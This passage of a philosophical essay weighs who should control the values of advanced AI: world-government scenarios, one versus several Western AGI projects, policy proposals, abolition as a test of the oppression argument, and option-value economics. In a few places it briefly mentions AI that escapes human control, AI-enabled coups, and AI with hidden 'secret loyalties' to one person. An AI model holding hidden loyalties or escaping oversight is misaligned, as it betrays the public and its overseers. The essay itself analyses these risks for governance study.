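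Continued competition would not necessarily preserve a variety of values. Karnofsky thinks the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings might outcompete everyone else and fill most of the galaxy. A group that wanted a life of leisure and prayer might lose its place in this future, even though nobody had imposed it. He also describes a more open future in which people deliberately prevent both permanent rule and ruthless competition. That would require measures strong enough to stop anyone who wanted either.

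Karnofsky says he is far from confident about any of this, and thinks AI could make this century exceptionally important even if lock-in proved impossible. His main doubt is whether competition would end. That doubt also applies to the case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that one institution is already dominant, but in practice someone would first have to eliminate the competition.

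### From the first AGI to a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first organisation to build AGI could become dominant without setting out to govern anyone. The organisation would have to decide which principles its AI should follow and who could change them, and the obvious choice for that role is its own governing board. If each generation of its AI systems then designed a better one, the result might be an intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up and soon produces superintelligence. The project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. Nobody could then force it to give power back, though it could choose to.

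A small lead could grow quickly in these conditions. When two economies both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between them stays the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a case in which growth itself accelerates, so that output at time *t* is *e* raised to the power of *t* squared. If two countries follow this path and one is a single unit of time ahead, its output is about 20 times the other's after one unit and about 150 times after two. Real economies run into shortages of energy, materials and factories, which might slow the leader and give others time to catch up.

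Forethought treats the outcome as a serious possibility that depends on how fast AI improves, for how long, and how much that improvement relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because the state it operates in starts with far more power and can take the company over. Other countries could threaten a national project with war, or refuse to supply the machines needed to make chips, unless it shared its AI. A coalition that already included the chip-making countries would face fewer such threats.

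So it matters who is on the board. The note favours a project led by a coalition of democratic governments, each with a fixed share of the votes, under explicitly interim rules. Fixed shares would prevent a country from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens. One argument for leaving out undemocratic countries comes from a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents approved of their own country being run by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

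The note also argues, less convincingly, that expanding a coalition from a hundred million people to all of humanity would add little moral diversity. Its reason is that this step multiplies the number of people represented by less than a hundred, whereas the step from one dictator to the coalition multiplies it by a hundred million. That may be true if the aim is for most moral views to have at least some supporters in the coalition. But the billions of people outside it would have no vote, even if some members shared their views.

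### One Western project or several?

Some people have proposed merging all Western AGI development into one project, or closing every project except the leading one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares this with leaving several projects to compete.

A single project would remove much of the incentive that competing companies have to cut corners on safety to finish first. But competition also has benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and try to appear more responsible than their rivals. A government might keep those benefits and regulate the race. The effect on China is uncertain. Combining the West's computers might give it a long enough lead to pause when AI became dangerous, but China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing more secrets or blockading Taiwan, which makes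 most of the world's advanced chips.

Security also matters, because thieves who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run the model themselves. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and if it were very large, it would have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit.

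Another argument for a single project is that one badly built AGI might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so each additional project could add risk. Suppose each project independently has a 5% chance of building an AI that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. With five projects, the chance that at least one does so is about 23%. The difference would be smaller if the projects used similar methods and so tended to succeed or fail together, or if competitors noticed mistakes that a single project would have missed.

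Hadshar and Davidson nevertheless guess that merging the projects would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. A company with competitors has to sell its best systems or lose customers, which gives many people access to powerful AI, while a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work more closely with a government headed by one president. Laws could require the project to share its technology and accept outside checks, but if it had enough power it might ignore them, and competitors would be harder to ignore.

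The extreme case is a coup. Dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may change sides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how a loyal army of robots would remove that check. Such an army could be used by an elected leader who refused to leave office, an insider who had planted hidden instructions, or a company that built its own. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, studies at greater length how a small group might use AI to seize power. Hadshar and Davidson worry particularly about secret loyalties, in which an AI appears to serve the public but would obey one person in a crisis. These would probably be easier to hide in a single project, where fewer independent experts could look for them.

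They are very unsure of their conclusion, which depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the risk was 50% might reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a slower and more careful project. They also think the difference between a good and a bad single project is bigger than the difference between one project and several. A carefully limited project might only train the basic models, test their safety, and share them with many companies that would adapt and sell them.

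A single Western project would become a singleton only if its lead were large enough for it to overpower China and other independent countries, or if they agreed to join. A singleton could also emerge from several projects, because one of them might pull ahead. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. This would keep competitors from falling hopelessly behind, but only if a government were still strong enough to enforce the rule.

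### What governments and companies have proposed

Most proposals discussed in late 2026 would centralise much less than this. After July's hacking incident, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower progress, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar call in an essay. President Trump then invited the companies' leaders to the White House. According to Townhall, each developer agreed to let third-party evaluators work inside its laboratories. The accord centralises some inspection, but it is voluntary and each company still chooses its own AI's values.

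The companies have also asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on safety. The exemption could let a few firms decide together how fast AI should advance, even if they never discussed values. The Townhall columnist calls the request dubious and instead wants a second accord, in which companies would devote at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. That proposal goes beyond safety because it would govern what companies use AI for.

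The United States Congress may pass binding rules on AI. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (2026), thinks bills to protect model weights and restrict chip exports to China could win wide support after November's elections. He also sees signs of support for protecting whistleblowers, making companies report accidents and requiring "kill switches". All these measures concern safety or security. President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

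Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to go further. She has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). A ban would let the state decide whether anyone may build such a system, without giving the state one of its own. Anthropic's position is more permissive. The company thinks regulators should block a model's release only if the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), a hostile article by the journalist Spencer Ackerman.

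Ackerman would prefer the government to own the companies. The business professor Kim Sung-jae describes milder ideas in *Why we need a TVA for AI* (2026). The title refers to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that has run dams and power stations in the American South since the 1930s. Some advocates want a larger public role in managing computing capacity, electricity, data, and AI models used for national defence. Others want governments to hold "golden shares", which would let them veto a company's decisions when public safety was at risk.

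A government with a veto can stop a dangerous product but cannot design a replacement. If it took over the laboratories to make AI safer, it would also decide what their AI systems valued, whether or not it had planned to. Adam Thierer objects to both control and ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs.

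A separate dispute is whether AI systems should make the final decisions, which critics call "handoverism". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), quotes a report by the news site Axios that many people at Anthropic think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. He suspects the report largely reflects what OpenAI says about its rival, and Jan Leike of Anthropic denies any such consensus. Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, has also rejected handing society over to AI, Common Dreams reports. Mowshowitz thinks most company leaders dislike the idea but have no workable alternative. A full handover would centralise values more completely than any bill before Congress, because people could no longer overrule the values the AI systems acted on.

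MacAskill's draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* is unusual in specifying who would control an AGI's values. It is a researcher's proposal, not government policy, and he has become more hesitant about it since writing it. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any AI using more than 10^27 basic computing operations. The project would also limit the principles its AI followed, for example by forbidding loyalty to one country or person. The treaty would therefore centralise decisions about safety and, to some extent, values.

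The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, including those about the AI's principles, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any change to the AI's principles, but would need the support of at least five other founders to make one. As a further check, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to kill switches in the data centres.

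The founding countries have about 760 million people, less than a tenth of humanity, but their combined 67% of the votes would be just enough to pass a major decision. Other countries could buy shares or receive small ones for good behaviour. Countries that stayed out but cooperated would receive some of the profits, and the project would promise never to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Even if it kept that promise for a thousand years and never interfered with them, it would still dominate them by Pettit's standard unless they had some way to enforce the promise.

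## Does every social order override someone?

Countries outside MacAskill's proposed treaty could fairly object to it. But without a treaty, whoever built AGI first might settle the same questions alone, and others could fairly object to that too. The oppression argument may therefore be too broad, because the same reasoning would condemn arrangements that nearly everyone accepts.

If the world protects the farms of the 15% and gives the 5% a few thousand stars, the 80% who wanted everything lose the future they believed in. If instead nobody is in charge and each group launches whatever ships it can, the 80% may still not get everything, and people who want a worldwide ban on some weapon won't get that either. Nobody could later stop a group from keeping slaves if it had settled stars that are easy to defend.

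Rawls accepted that even a just society has no room for some ways of life. Berlin, whom *Persuasion* quotes on this point, thought such losses were unavoidable.

### The abolition of slavery

In the late 1780s, a small group of activists in London began campaigning against the transatlantic slave trade. Before then, most Britons who thought about the trade at all would have considered it unalterable, according to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023). Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and for decades the navy also stopped other nations' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing the trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years.

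Abolition had all four features of the projects the oppression argument is aimed at. It had worldwide scope, it excluded every society built on slavery, navies and armies enforced it, and its supporters wanted it to last forever. It also had dissenters with their own vision, such as the American slaveholders who called slavery a positive good and the basis of a stable society.

MacAskill attributes the end of slavery mainly to moral campaigning. Eric Schliesser complains in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* that this account credits moral change rather than revolution, war or payments to slaveowners. The British government paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. In Haiti the enslaved won their freedom by revolution, and in the United States slavery ended only after a civil war that killed roughly 700,000 people. In a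 later Crooked Timber post, Schliesser predicts that people who reject MacAskill's moral principles will find his programme repugnant and resist it. Slaveholders resisted abolition too, so resistance does not show that a project is unjust.

So the first four premises of the oppression argument were true of abolition, yet few people now think abolition oppressed slaveholders. The argument's weak point is the unstated assumption that coercing people for the sake of a project always oppresses them.

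Counting the people on each side does not fix the argument. In the American slave states in 1860, free people outnumbered the enslaved by about two to one, and abolition would have been just as right if the ratio had been ten to one. A better explanation of why it was right is that slaveholders wanted to control other people's lives, while the enslaved wanted to control their own. Ronald Dworkin drew a similar line in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) between personal preferences, which concern a person's own goods and opportunities, and external preferences, which concern what other people should have. On this view, someone who loses only the power to run another person's life has a weak complaint, and so would the 80% if they could not move the 15% off the Earth. But the distinction is less useful for star systems, because nobody lives there yet.

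A justified project may also give its agents power that they later use for other purposes. Wyman-McCarthy writes that British scholars and the public long treated antislavery as proof that their empire was good for the world. In 1851 the British navy attacked Lagos and replaced its ruler, partly to suppress the slave trade there. Ten years later Britain annexed the town, though the case for freeing captives from slave ships did not justify governing it.

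### The harm principle

John Stuart Mill proposed a general rule for telling justified force from unjustified force. His harm principle, set out in *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good is not a sufficient reason. Slavery harms others, so the principle permits abolition. It also protects the 15%, since adults who live unaltered on the Earth harm nobody by doing so.

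Mill's principle is harder to apply to children. Suppose the alterations the 80% have adopted prevent ageing. The 15% refuse them for their babies, who will die at about age 80 instead of living for thousands of years. The 80% could call this harm and point out that courts today order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses. The 15% would reply that a natural lifespan is part of a good human life and that the alteration is the real harm. Mill's principle cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what harm is.

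If the 80% reach every star first, the 5% lose the future they wanted, but it isn't clear that anyone has harmed them. Mill pointed out that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from the disappointment of the other candidates. He thought society owed the losers no protection unless the winner had used fraud, treachery or force. By that reasoning, the 80% do nothing wrong by building faster ships. An objection that they leave the 5% worse off than a fair division would have done needs a theory of fair division, which the harm principle does not include.

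Mill also denied the harm principle's protection to children and to the peoples he called barbarians, for whom he thought despotism was legitimate if it improved them. In *Against Bloodless Liberalism*, Pepinsky (2022) summarises a related complaint by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that liberals in practice behaved terribly towards people who lived on valuable land or could be forced to harvest sugar and cotton, and found it helpful to argue that such people were not really people. The 15% live on land that the 80% want. If the 80% became far more intelligent than unaltered humans, they might regard the 15% much as Mill regarded barbarians, and could then seize the Earth while still professing the harm principle.

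### Reasons that others could accept

Under Rawls's test, citizens may use state power on basic constitutional matters only if they offer reasons that they could expect others, as free and equal people, to reasonably accept. The 80% would fail this test if their only reason for taking every star was that their way of life was the best.

In his 1994 review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel doubted that the test could have condemned slavery while it still existed. In 1858 Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas debated whether slavery should spread into new American territories. Douglas wanted to set the moral question aside and let the people of each territory decide, because he thought only this would hold the country together. Lincoln replied that a person could be neutral about slavery only if he saw nothing wrong with it.

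Sandel argues that Rawls would struggle to explain why Lincoln was right about slavery. Rawls wanted to rely on ideas of citizenship already present in a country's political culture, and American political culture in 1858 arguably allowed for slavery. The Supreme Court had recently ruled that Black Americans were not citizens. Abolitionists usually argued from religion, and Rawls did not want citizens to settle constitutional questions on religious grounds.

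Rawls answered in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that slavery clearly violates equal basic liberties, so Lincoln's view was reasonable and Douglas's was not. He also came to allow religious arguments, as long as those who use them offer more public reasons in due course. His answer on slavery is right, but it assumes that the enslaved were among the free and equal people to whom others owed reasons, which many of Douglas's supporters denied. Anyone who uses the test must first make a moral decision about who counts.

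The test also fails when people divide the stars. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion. If each person received an equal share, the 5% would get about 5 billion stars. If each of the three groups received an equal share, the 5% would get about 33 billion. If each group received only what its way of life needed, the 5% might get a few thousand. Sensible people could defend any of these divisions in good faith. Gaus and Sandel both point out that free people disagree about justice as well as about religion.

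The test also applies to the 80%. If they reject every division that leaves anything to anyone else, Rawls would call them unreasonable and allow the state to contain them. That may be right, but it still means overriding a large majority.

### Is a liberal order neutral?

Many liberals would say that their kind of order is different because it follows the principle of liberal neutrality, which holds that a state should not favour one view of the good life over another. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* describes this as a way to keep the peace over disputes that seem impossible to resolve, such as those about abortion, divorce and gay relationships. The alternative is for the state to coerce people on behalf of one side, which liberals expect to lead to conflict and oppression.

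A state can be neutral in its aims without having neutral effects. In 1983 some fundamentalist Christian families in Hawkins County, Tennessee, asked a public school to excuse their children from a series of reading books. The books did not attack Christianity, but they presented many beliefs and ways of life side by side, and the parents thought this alone taught children to treat their faith as one option among several. A federal appeals court ruled against the families in 1987, and Stephen Macedo, a liberal political theorist, has defended the ruling.

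Deneen (2013), in *Religious Liberty after Liberalism*, praises Macedo for admitting that liberalism does not offer a level playing field, that it seeks to be dominant, and that it fosters a "certain religious homogeneity". Toleration is also worth less when few others share one's beliefs. The interviewer in The UnPopulist's *Under Liberalism, a "Civil" War Avoids a Nasty, Actual One*, a conversation with the philosopher Chandran Kukathas, gives the example of a believer whom everyone tolerates but who has no fellow believers in her town.

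Defenders of neutrality usually mention neutrality of effect only to dismiss it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, which adds that the philosopher Steven Wall thinks they do so too quickly. But they have a good reason, because if few people want to be monks, a state could keep monasteries as popular as football clubs only by paying people to join or stopping them from leaving. Rawls accepted that the institutions of a free society influence which doctrines gain followers. He claimed neutrality of aim but thought neutrality of effect was impossible.

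Other liberals reject neutrality altogether. Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* that Raz thought the state should actively promote people's good. Raz's liberalism is openly a project with a vision of the good life, and its dissenters include communities that value obedience above autonomy. Pepinsky reports that Bright thinks liberal assumptions are so common that most people do not notice them.

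The critics are right that liberalism shapes everyone who lives under it, but they have not shown that it shapes people as heavily as its rivals do. After the Tennessee families lost their dispute over textbooks, they could still send their children to a church school, teach them at home or campaign for a new school board. Stalin's government left religious parents far fewer ways to pass on their faith.

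### Would it be reckless not to entrench good values?

A permanent liberal order would be much more like the projects that worry dissenters. MacAskill thinks the United States Constitution could lead to one if AI systems come to enforce its ideas. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, he compares a government that could reload its original AI to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

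It matters which of the founders' values the ghosts would defend. The Constitution let each state count three-fifths of its enslaved population toward its seats in the House, and required the return of people who had escaped slavery. It also stopped Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808, and another article barred amending that clause until then. Madison owned more than a hundred slaves. Americans now admire the Constitution partly because of later amendments that the founders did not write.

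Thomas Jefferson worried about binding later generations, and in 1789 he wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that frequent expiry would weaken respect for government and encourage factions to fight over each renewal. The US Constitution has lasted, but it is hard to change. Three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment, so the 13 smallest, which have less than 5% of the population, could block one.

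The argument for entrenching good values is that worse values might otherwise win later. In the same essay, MacAskill writes that failing to lock in one's values might seem "morally reckless", since a fascist regime could take over a society that had left itself open. In the United States, for example, the Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, but Southern states got round it with literacy tests, poll taxes and other devices. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. An AI that reliably enforced the amendment might have prevented decades of oppression.

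Historians' work on abolition supports the worry that good values may lose. Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that the British movement depended on unusual conditions after the loss of the American colonies, and Wyman-McCarthy reports that almost all scholars now at least imply that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. If abolition was not inevitable, people who have won such a victory cannot assume that their descendants will keep it.

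But the same history makes entrenchment look dangerous. If Europeans had been able to make their institutions permanent in 1750, they would probably have made slavery permanent. In early 1861, both houses of the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. Its supporters hoped to keep the peace, and many slaveholders sincerely feared what would happen if their opponents won.

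Every faction can use the recklessness argument. MacAskill adds that a fascist would not want to risk his regime falling to communism or liberal democracy. Suppose ten factions have incompatible values, each is 90% sure that it is right, and each is equally likely to gain power first. If the winner entrenches its values, the chance that they are the right ones is at most 10%. And if all ten accept the argument, each has a reason to seize power before the others.

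This does not show that all ten are equally mistaken. An abolitionist had much better reasons than a slaveholder, and the slaveholder's confidence was no reason to doubt that slavery was wrong. But both could be equally confident, so a society cannot safely let a faction entrench its values merely because the faction is sure of them. The danger also depends on how much the faction entrenches. A permanent ban on slavery would leave room for thousands of ways of life, while a permanent commitment to the life the 80% favour would leave room for one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could resist all change except from sources that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

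### Comparing what different orders rule out

Since some loss is unavoidable, a social order is not oppressive merely because it overrides someone. But social orders differ greatly in how much they rule out, for whom, and whether the people they override have any remedy.

Suppose the 5% receive 5,000 of the galaxy's 100 billion star systems. The 80% lose one twenty-millionth of the stars they wanted, while the 5% gain everything their vision requires. Measured as a share of what each side wanted, refusing the 5% would be far worse than giving them the stars. The 80% might instead count the lives those stars could support. If each system could support a trillion of the best possible lives, people who want as many such lives as possible would see giving up five quadrillion of them as an enormous loss. They might be sincere, but anyone who accepts this way of counting would have to refuse the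 5% even a single star.

It also matters who loses what. Abolition took away slaveholders' power over other people but left the slaveholders in charge of their own lives. Expelling the 15% from the Earth would take away the life they were already living. The 5% would lose a life they had only hoped for. Most people would consider that a smaller loss than expulsion, though the 5%'s descendants would never get the chance to live that life either.

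After abolition, British slaveholders could still vote, sit in Parliament and argue for slavery's return. If the 80% had to leave a few thousand stars to others, they could still try to persuade the settlers to join them. The 5% would have no comparable remedy if the 80% took every star, because they could persuade millions of people and still have nowhere to go. Political remedies can also be misused, as when white Southerners used their votes and seats after the Civil War to take the vote away from Black citizens. A social order can limit that danger by letting people campaign for almost anything except the power to silence others.

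It is harder to say whether a permanent liberal order overrides anyone. It would rule out a state religion everywhere and forever, even if most people came to want one. A believer could still live devoutly, raise her children in her faith and found a town of fellow believers, but she could never give that town the power to punish people who stopped believing. She would lose very little if she only wants a devout life, but if her vision requires other people's obedience, she would lose all of it. How seriously to take that loss depends on whether a wish to rule others deserves any weight.

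## What is the case for keeping options open, and how does it differ from the oppression argument?

A permanent order could be a terrible mistake even if it overrode nobody. People who fear such a mistake often say that humanity should keep its options open. This argument began as a point about land use, and it doesn't depend on there being anyone to oppress. It would apply equally to a hermit deciding whether to cut down the only tree on his island. It is easy to confuse with the oppression argument because both are reasons not to commit everyone to a single vision too early.

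### Forests and ring roads

Suppose the most convenient route for a ring road around Paris runs through public forests. If planners build there, the forests are gone, but if they wait, they can still build later. They don't know how much people will value the forests in thirty years, so they average several estimates and treat the result as certain. Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) used this example to show that planners who reason this way make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) reached a similar result about developing wild land.

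Anthony Fisher later set the argument out in its simplest form, in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner can leave a piece of land wild now and decide later whether to develop it, but if she develops it now, it stays developed. Write W for the later benefit of wild land and D for the later benefit of developed land. She knows neither amount yet, but she will learn both before the later decision. The option value of leaving the land wild is then

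E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

where E stands for the expected value, an average of the possible amounts weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what she can expect if she learns both amounts and then picks the larger. The second is what she can expect if she learns nothing and picks whichever has the higher average. The difference is never negative, because an owner who has learned more can always make the choice she would have made anyway. Fisher remarks that ignoring it may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts have done so, himself included.

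The formula also gives the value of postponing an investment. A firm that could build a factory this year or next holds something like a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. Fisher stresses that the right to postpone has value only if the firm will learn something in the meantime, and that this information has value only if the firm can still act on it. For the same reason, *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. An owner who develops her land at once can't use later information to decide whether to develop it.

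The argument for keeping options open does not always favour leaving things alone, because an irrevocable decision to preserve something closes off options too. In an example from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, a forest may or may not contain valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later yields 140 either way. At even odds, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190, but waiting is worth 230, because the owner can still clear the forest if it turns out not to contain the information.

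Option value can be large or small. The OECD chapter reports a study by Bulte and colleagues of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake. The cost of having to commit before learning more was over 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvement.

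These results are most secure for all-or-nothing choices. The 80% could also commit a tenth of their stars and wait with the rest, and economists have disagreed about whether the prospect of learning more always favours a smaller commitment. In one apparent exception, a firm must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, and under some conditions the prospect of learning the price leads it to buy more. But Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that such cases rest on too narrow a definition of flexibility, and that real exceptions are unusual. A firm with plenty of machines can expand when the price is good, so building something is sometimes the most flexible choice.

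### A vision that might be wrong

Suppose the 80% think there is a 60% chance that their vision is right, meaning either that it is true or only that they would endorse it after careful thought. A future devoted to the vision is worth 100 if the vision is right and 0 if it is wrong. A rival way of life is worth 0 if the vision is right and 80 if it is wrong. Once the 80% have sent out ships with fixed instructions, nobody can call the ships back.

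If they commit now, they can expect 0.6 × 100 = 60. Committing to the rival would give them only 0.4 × 80 = 32. But they could also spend a century investigating. Suppose this costs 10, because people go without the benefits of settling space in the meantime, and reveals the truth. They can then expect

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 − 10 = 82.

Waiting is better by 22. In Fisher's formula, the option value is 92 − 60 = 32, and the delay offsets 10 of it.

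The result depends on what the rival is worth if the vision is right. If the rival were worth 80 in either case, the 80% could choose it today and get 80 for certain, so a century of investigation would gain them only 2. Because a good enough compromise can leave so little to gain from waiting, the OECD chapter compares waiting with the better of the two immediate choices.

The result also depends on how confident the 80% are. If they were 90% sure of their vision, committing now would yield 90 and waiting would yield 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 − 10 = 88. The two options are equal at 87.5% confidence. So the more certain people are of a vision, the less reason they see to wait, even though their neighbours may think they are the ones who most need to.

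### Humanity's options

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to humanity as a whole in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He writes that people today may be confused about what is ultimately valuable, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he sees great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability, so he thinks preventing one should come first.

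His definition covers extinction and also what he calls flawed realisation, in which humanity develops all the technology it ever will but ends up in a permanently and badly defective state. An example would be the 80% committing everything to a mistaken vision.

Bostrom thinks a society might need new technology or new institutions before it is safe enough to take its time, so keeping options open doesn't mean keeping the world as it is. He compares humanity to a rocket that has left the launch pad. It is burning fuel at a rate it can't sustain, but if it slowed down to hover, it would eventually fall. It might do better to burn fuel faster until it has escaped Earth's gravity.

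People might learn, for example, how much weight to give each animal's welfare. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of life as it is today, including farmed and wild animals, spreading to other planets. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each animal by its number of neurons. It was negative when they used the square root of that number, which gives an animal with a hundredth of a human's neurons a tenth of a human's weight instead of a hundredth. They have low confidence in many of their assumptions, and nobody knows which weighting is correct, if either is. Someone who had to decide today whether to settle the galaxy would not know whether it would do more good than harm.

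Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb for altruists, called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects it as the only priority. The rule would make sense if nearly every likely future were either extremely good or close to worthless. If many likely futures lie in between, people can also do a great deal of good by moving from one of them to a better one. In the example above, an outcome worth 80 is much worse than one worth 100, but it is hardly a catastrophe.

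Keeping options open can involve ordinary legislation. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests restricting how fast anyone takes resources in space, and requiring international agreement for claims to resources beyond the solar system. It also suggests slowing down an intelligence explosion and giving new institutions an expiry date. It favours such temporary arrangements where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, for example about what rights AI systems should have. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, started under interim agreements. Negotiations over permanent terms began five years later, and the terms came into force four years after that. The essay describes its proposals as tentative and says many will probably prove misguided or even harmful.

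### When waiting does not help

The example assumed that a century of investigation would reveal the truth. As the OECD chapter points out, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A factory owner who waits a year can look up the price, but nobody can look up the best way to live in the same way, and further reflection may not bring people to agree.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the investigation is reliable enough. Suppose it identifies the right vision with probability *a*, whichever vision that is, and the 80% act on the result. They can then expect 92*a* − 10, which is more than the 60 they can expect from committing at once only if *a* is above about 0.76. An investigation that is right three times in four would leave them slightly worse off than not waiting.

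People also have to act on what they learn. Perhaps the 80% discover that their vision is wrong but have spent a century teaching their children to love it. If they change course with probability *q* and otherwise carry on, waiting yields

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80*q* − 10 = 50 + 32*q*.

Waiting is better than committing at once only if *q* is more than about 0.31. The calculation is the same whether they fail to change because they don't care or because they no longer can.

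A more damaging criticism is that *q* is likely to be lowest in the worst futures. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the EA Forum, mainly addresses a stronger claim than Bostrom's, which is that even someone who doubts whether humanity's future will be good should prevent extinction, because later generations can always decide to stop. The post replies that the inhabitants of a terrible world would probably lack the power or the goodwill to do that, since a world whose inhabitants had both would be unlikely to be so terrible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue similarly that people wise enough to refrain from settling space badly would probably have settled it fairly well anyway. Most of the expected harm, they say, comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people would today.

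Suppose, for example, that the 80%'s vision is wrong, that the rival vision is worth 80, and that the 80%'s successors are equally likely to be careful or callous. Careful successors would soften the original vision enough to make it worth 60 if they kept it, but they would switch to the rival and gain 20. Callous successors would run the original vision so cruelly that it was worth −200, so switching would gain 280, but they would never switch. Multiplying the 50% chance of switching by the average gain of 150 gives 75. The true expected gain is only 10, which is half of 20, because nearly all the potential gain is in the callous case, where nobody would switch.

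Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, describes this as a problem for people who are unsure how much weight to give preventing suffering. They might decide to prevent extinction now and leave moral philosophy to their descendants. He objects that careful and modest descendants would already have averted most bad futures. He sees a greater danger that something goes wrong by accident and compassionate people lose control. Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected together, the distances may make it much harder to coordinate afterwards. Someone on a planet a thousand light years away would receive the results of that reflection a thousand years late, and might ignore them.

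Despite this criticism, Gloor thinks option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not by an overwhelming margin. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that efforts to prevent extinction are positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, partly because they think future agents are much more likely to value things people today value or are neutral about than to value exactly the things people today consider bad. Rozendal (2019), however, calls option value "neither clearly positive, nor big" in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*.

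The criticism is also much stronger against relying on survival than against preventing lock-in. One reader of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* complained that its title suggests an attack on option value in general. Preventing extinction keeps somebody in charge without making them wise, whereas preventing a dictatorship, or keeping several parties able to govern, directly affects whether the people in charge can change course. If such measures raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.6, the value of waiting would rise from about 56 to about 69, making it the better choice instead of a mistake.

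Waiting also keeps options for harm open, which another reader of the post calls "option disvalue". While the 80% are investigating, a smaller and more ruthless group might seize power and bring about a future worth −100. If the chance of this is *s*, and the investigation is otherwise perfect, waiting yields 82(1 − *s*) − 100*s*, which falls below 60 once *s* passes about 12%. A careful majority in a dangerous world could therefore have good reason to act early even if it was very unsure of its own vision.

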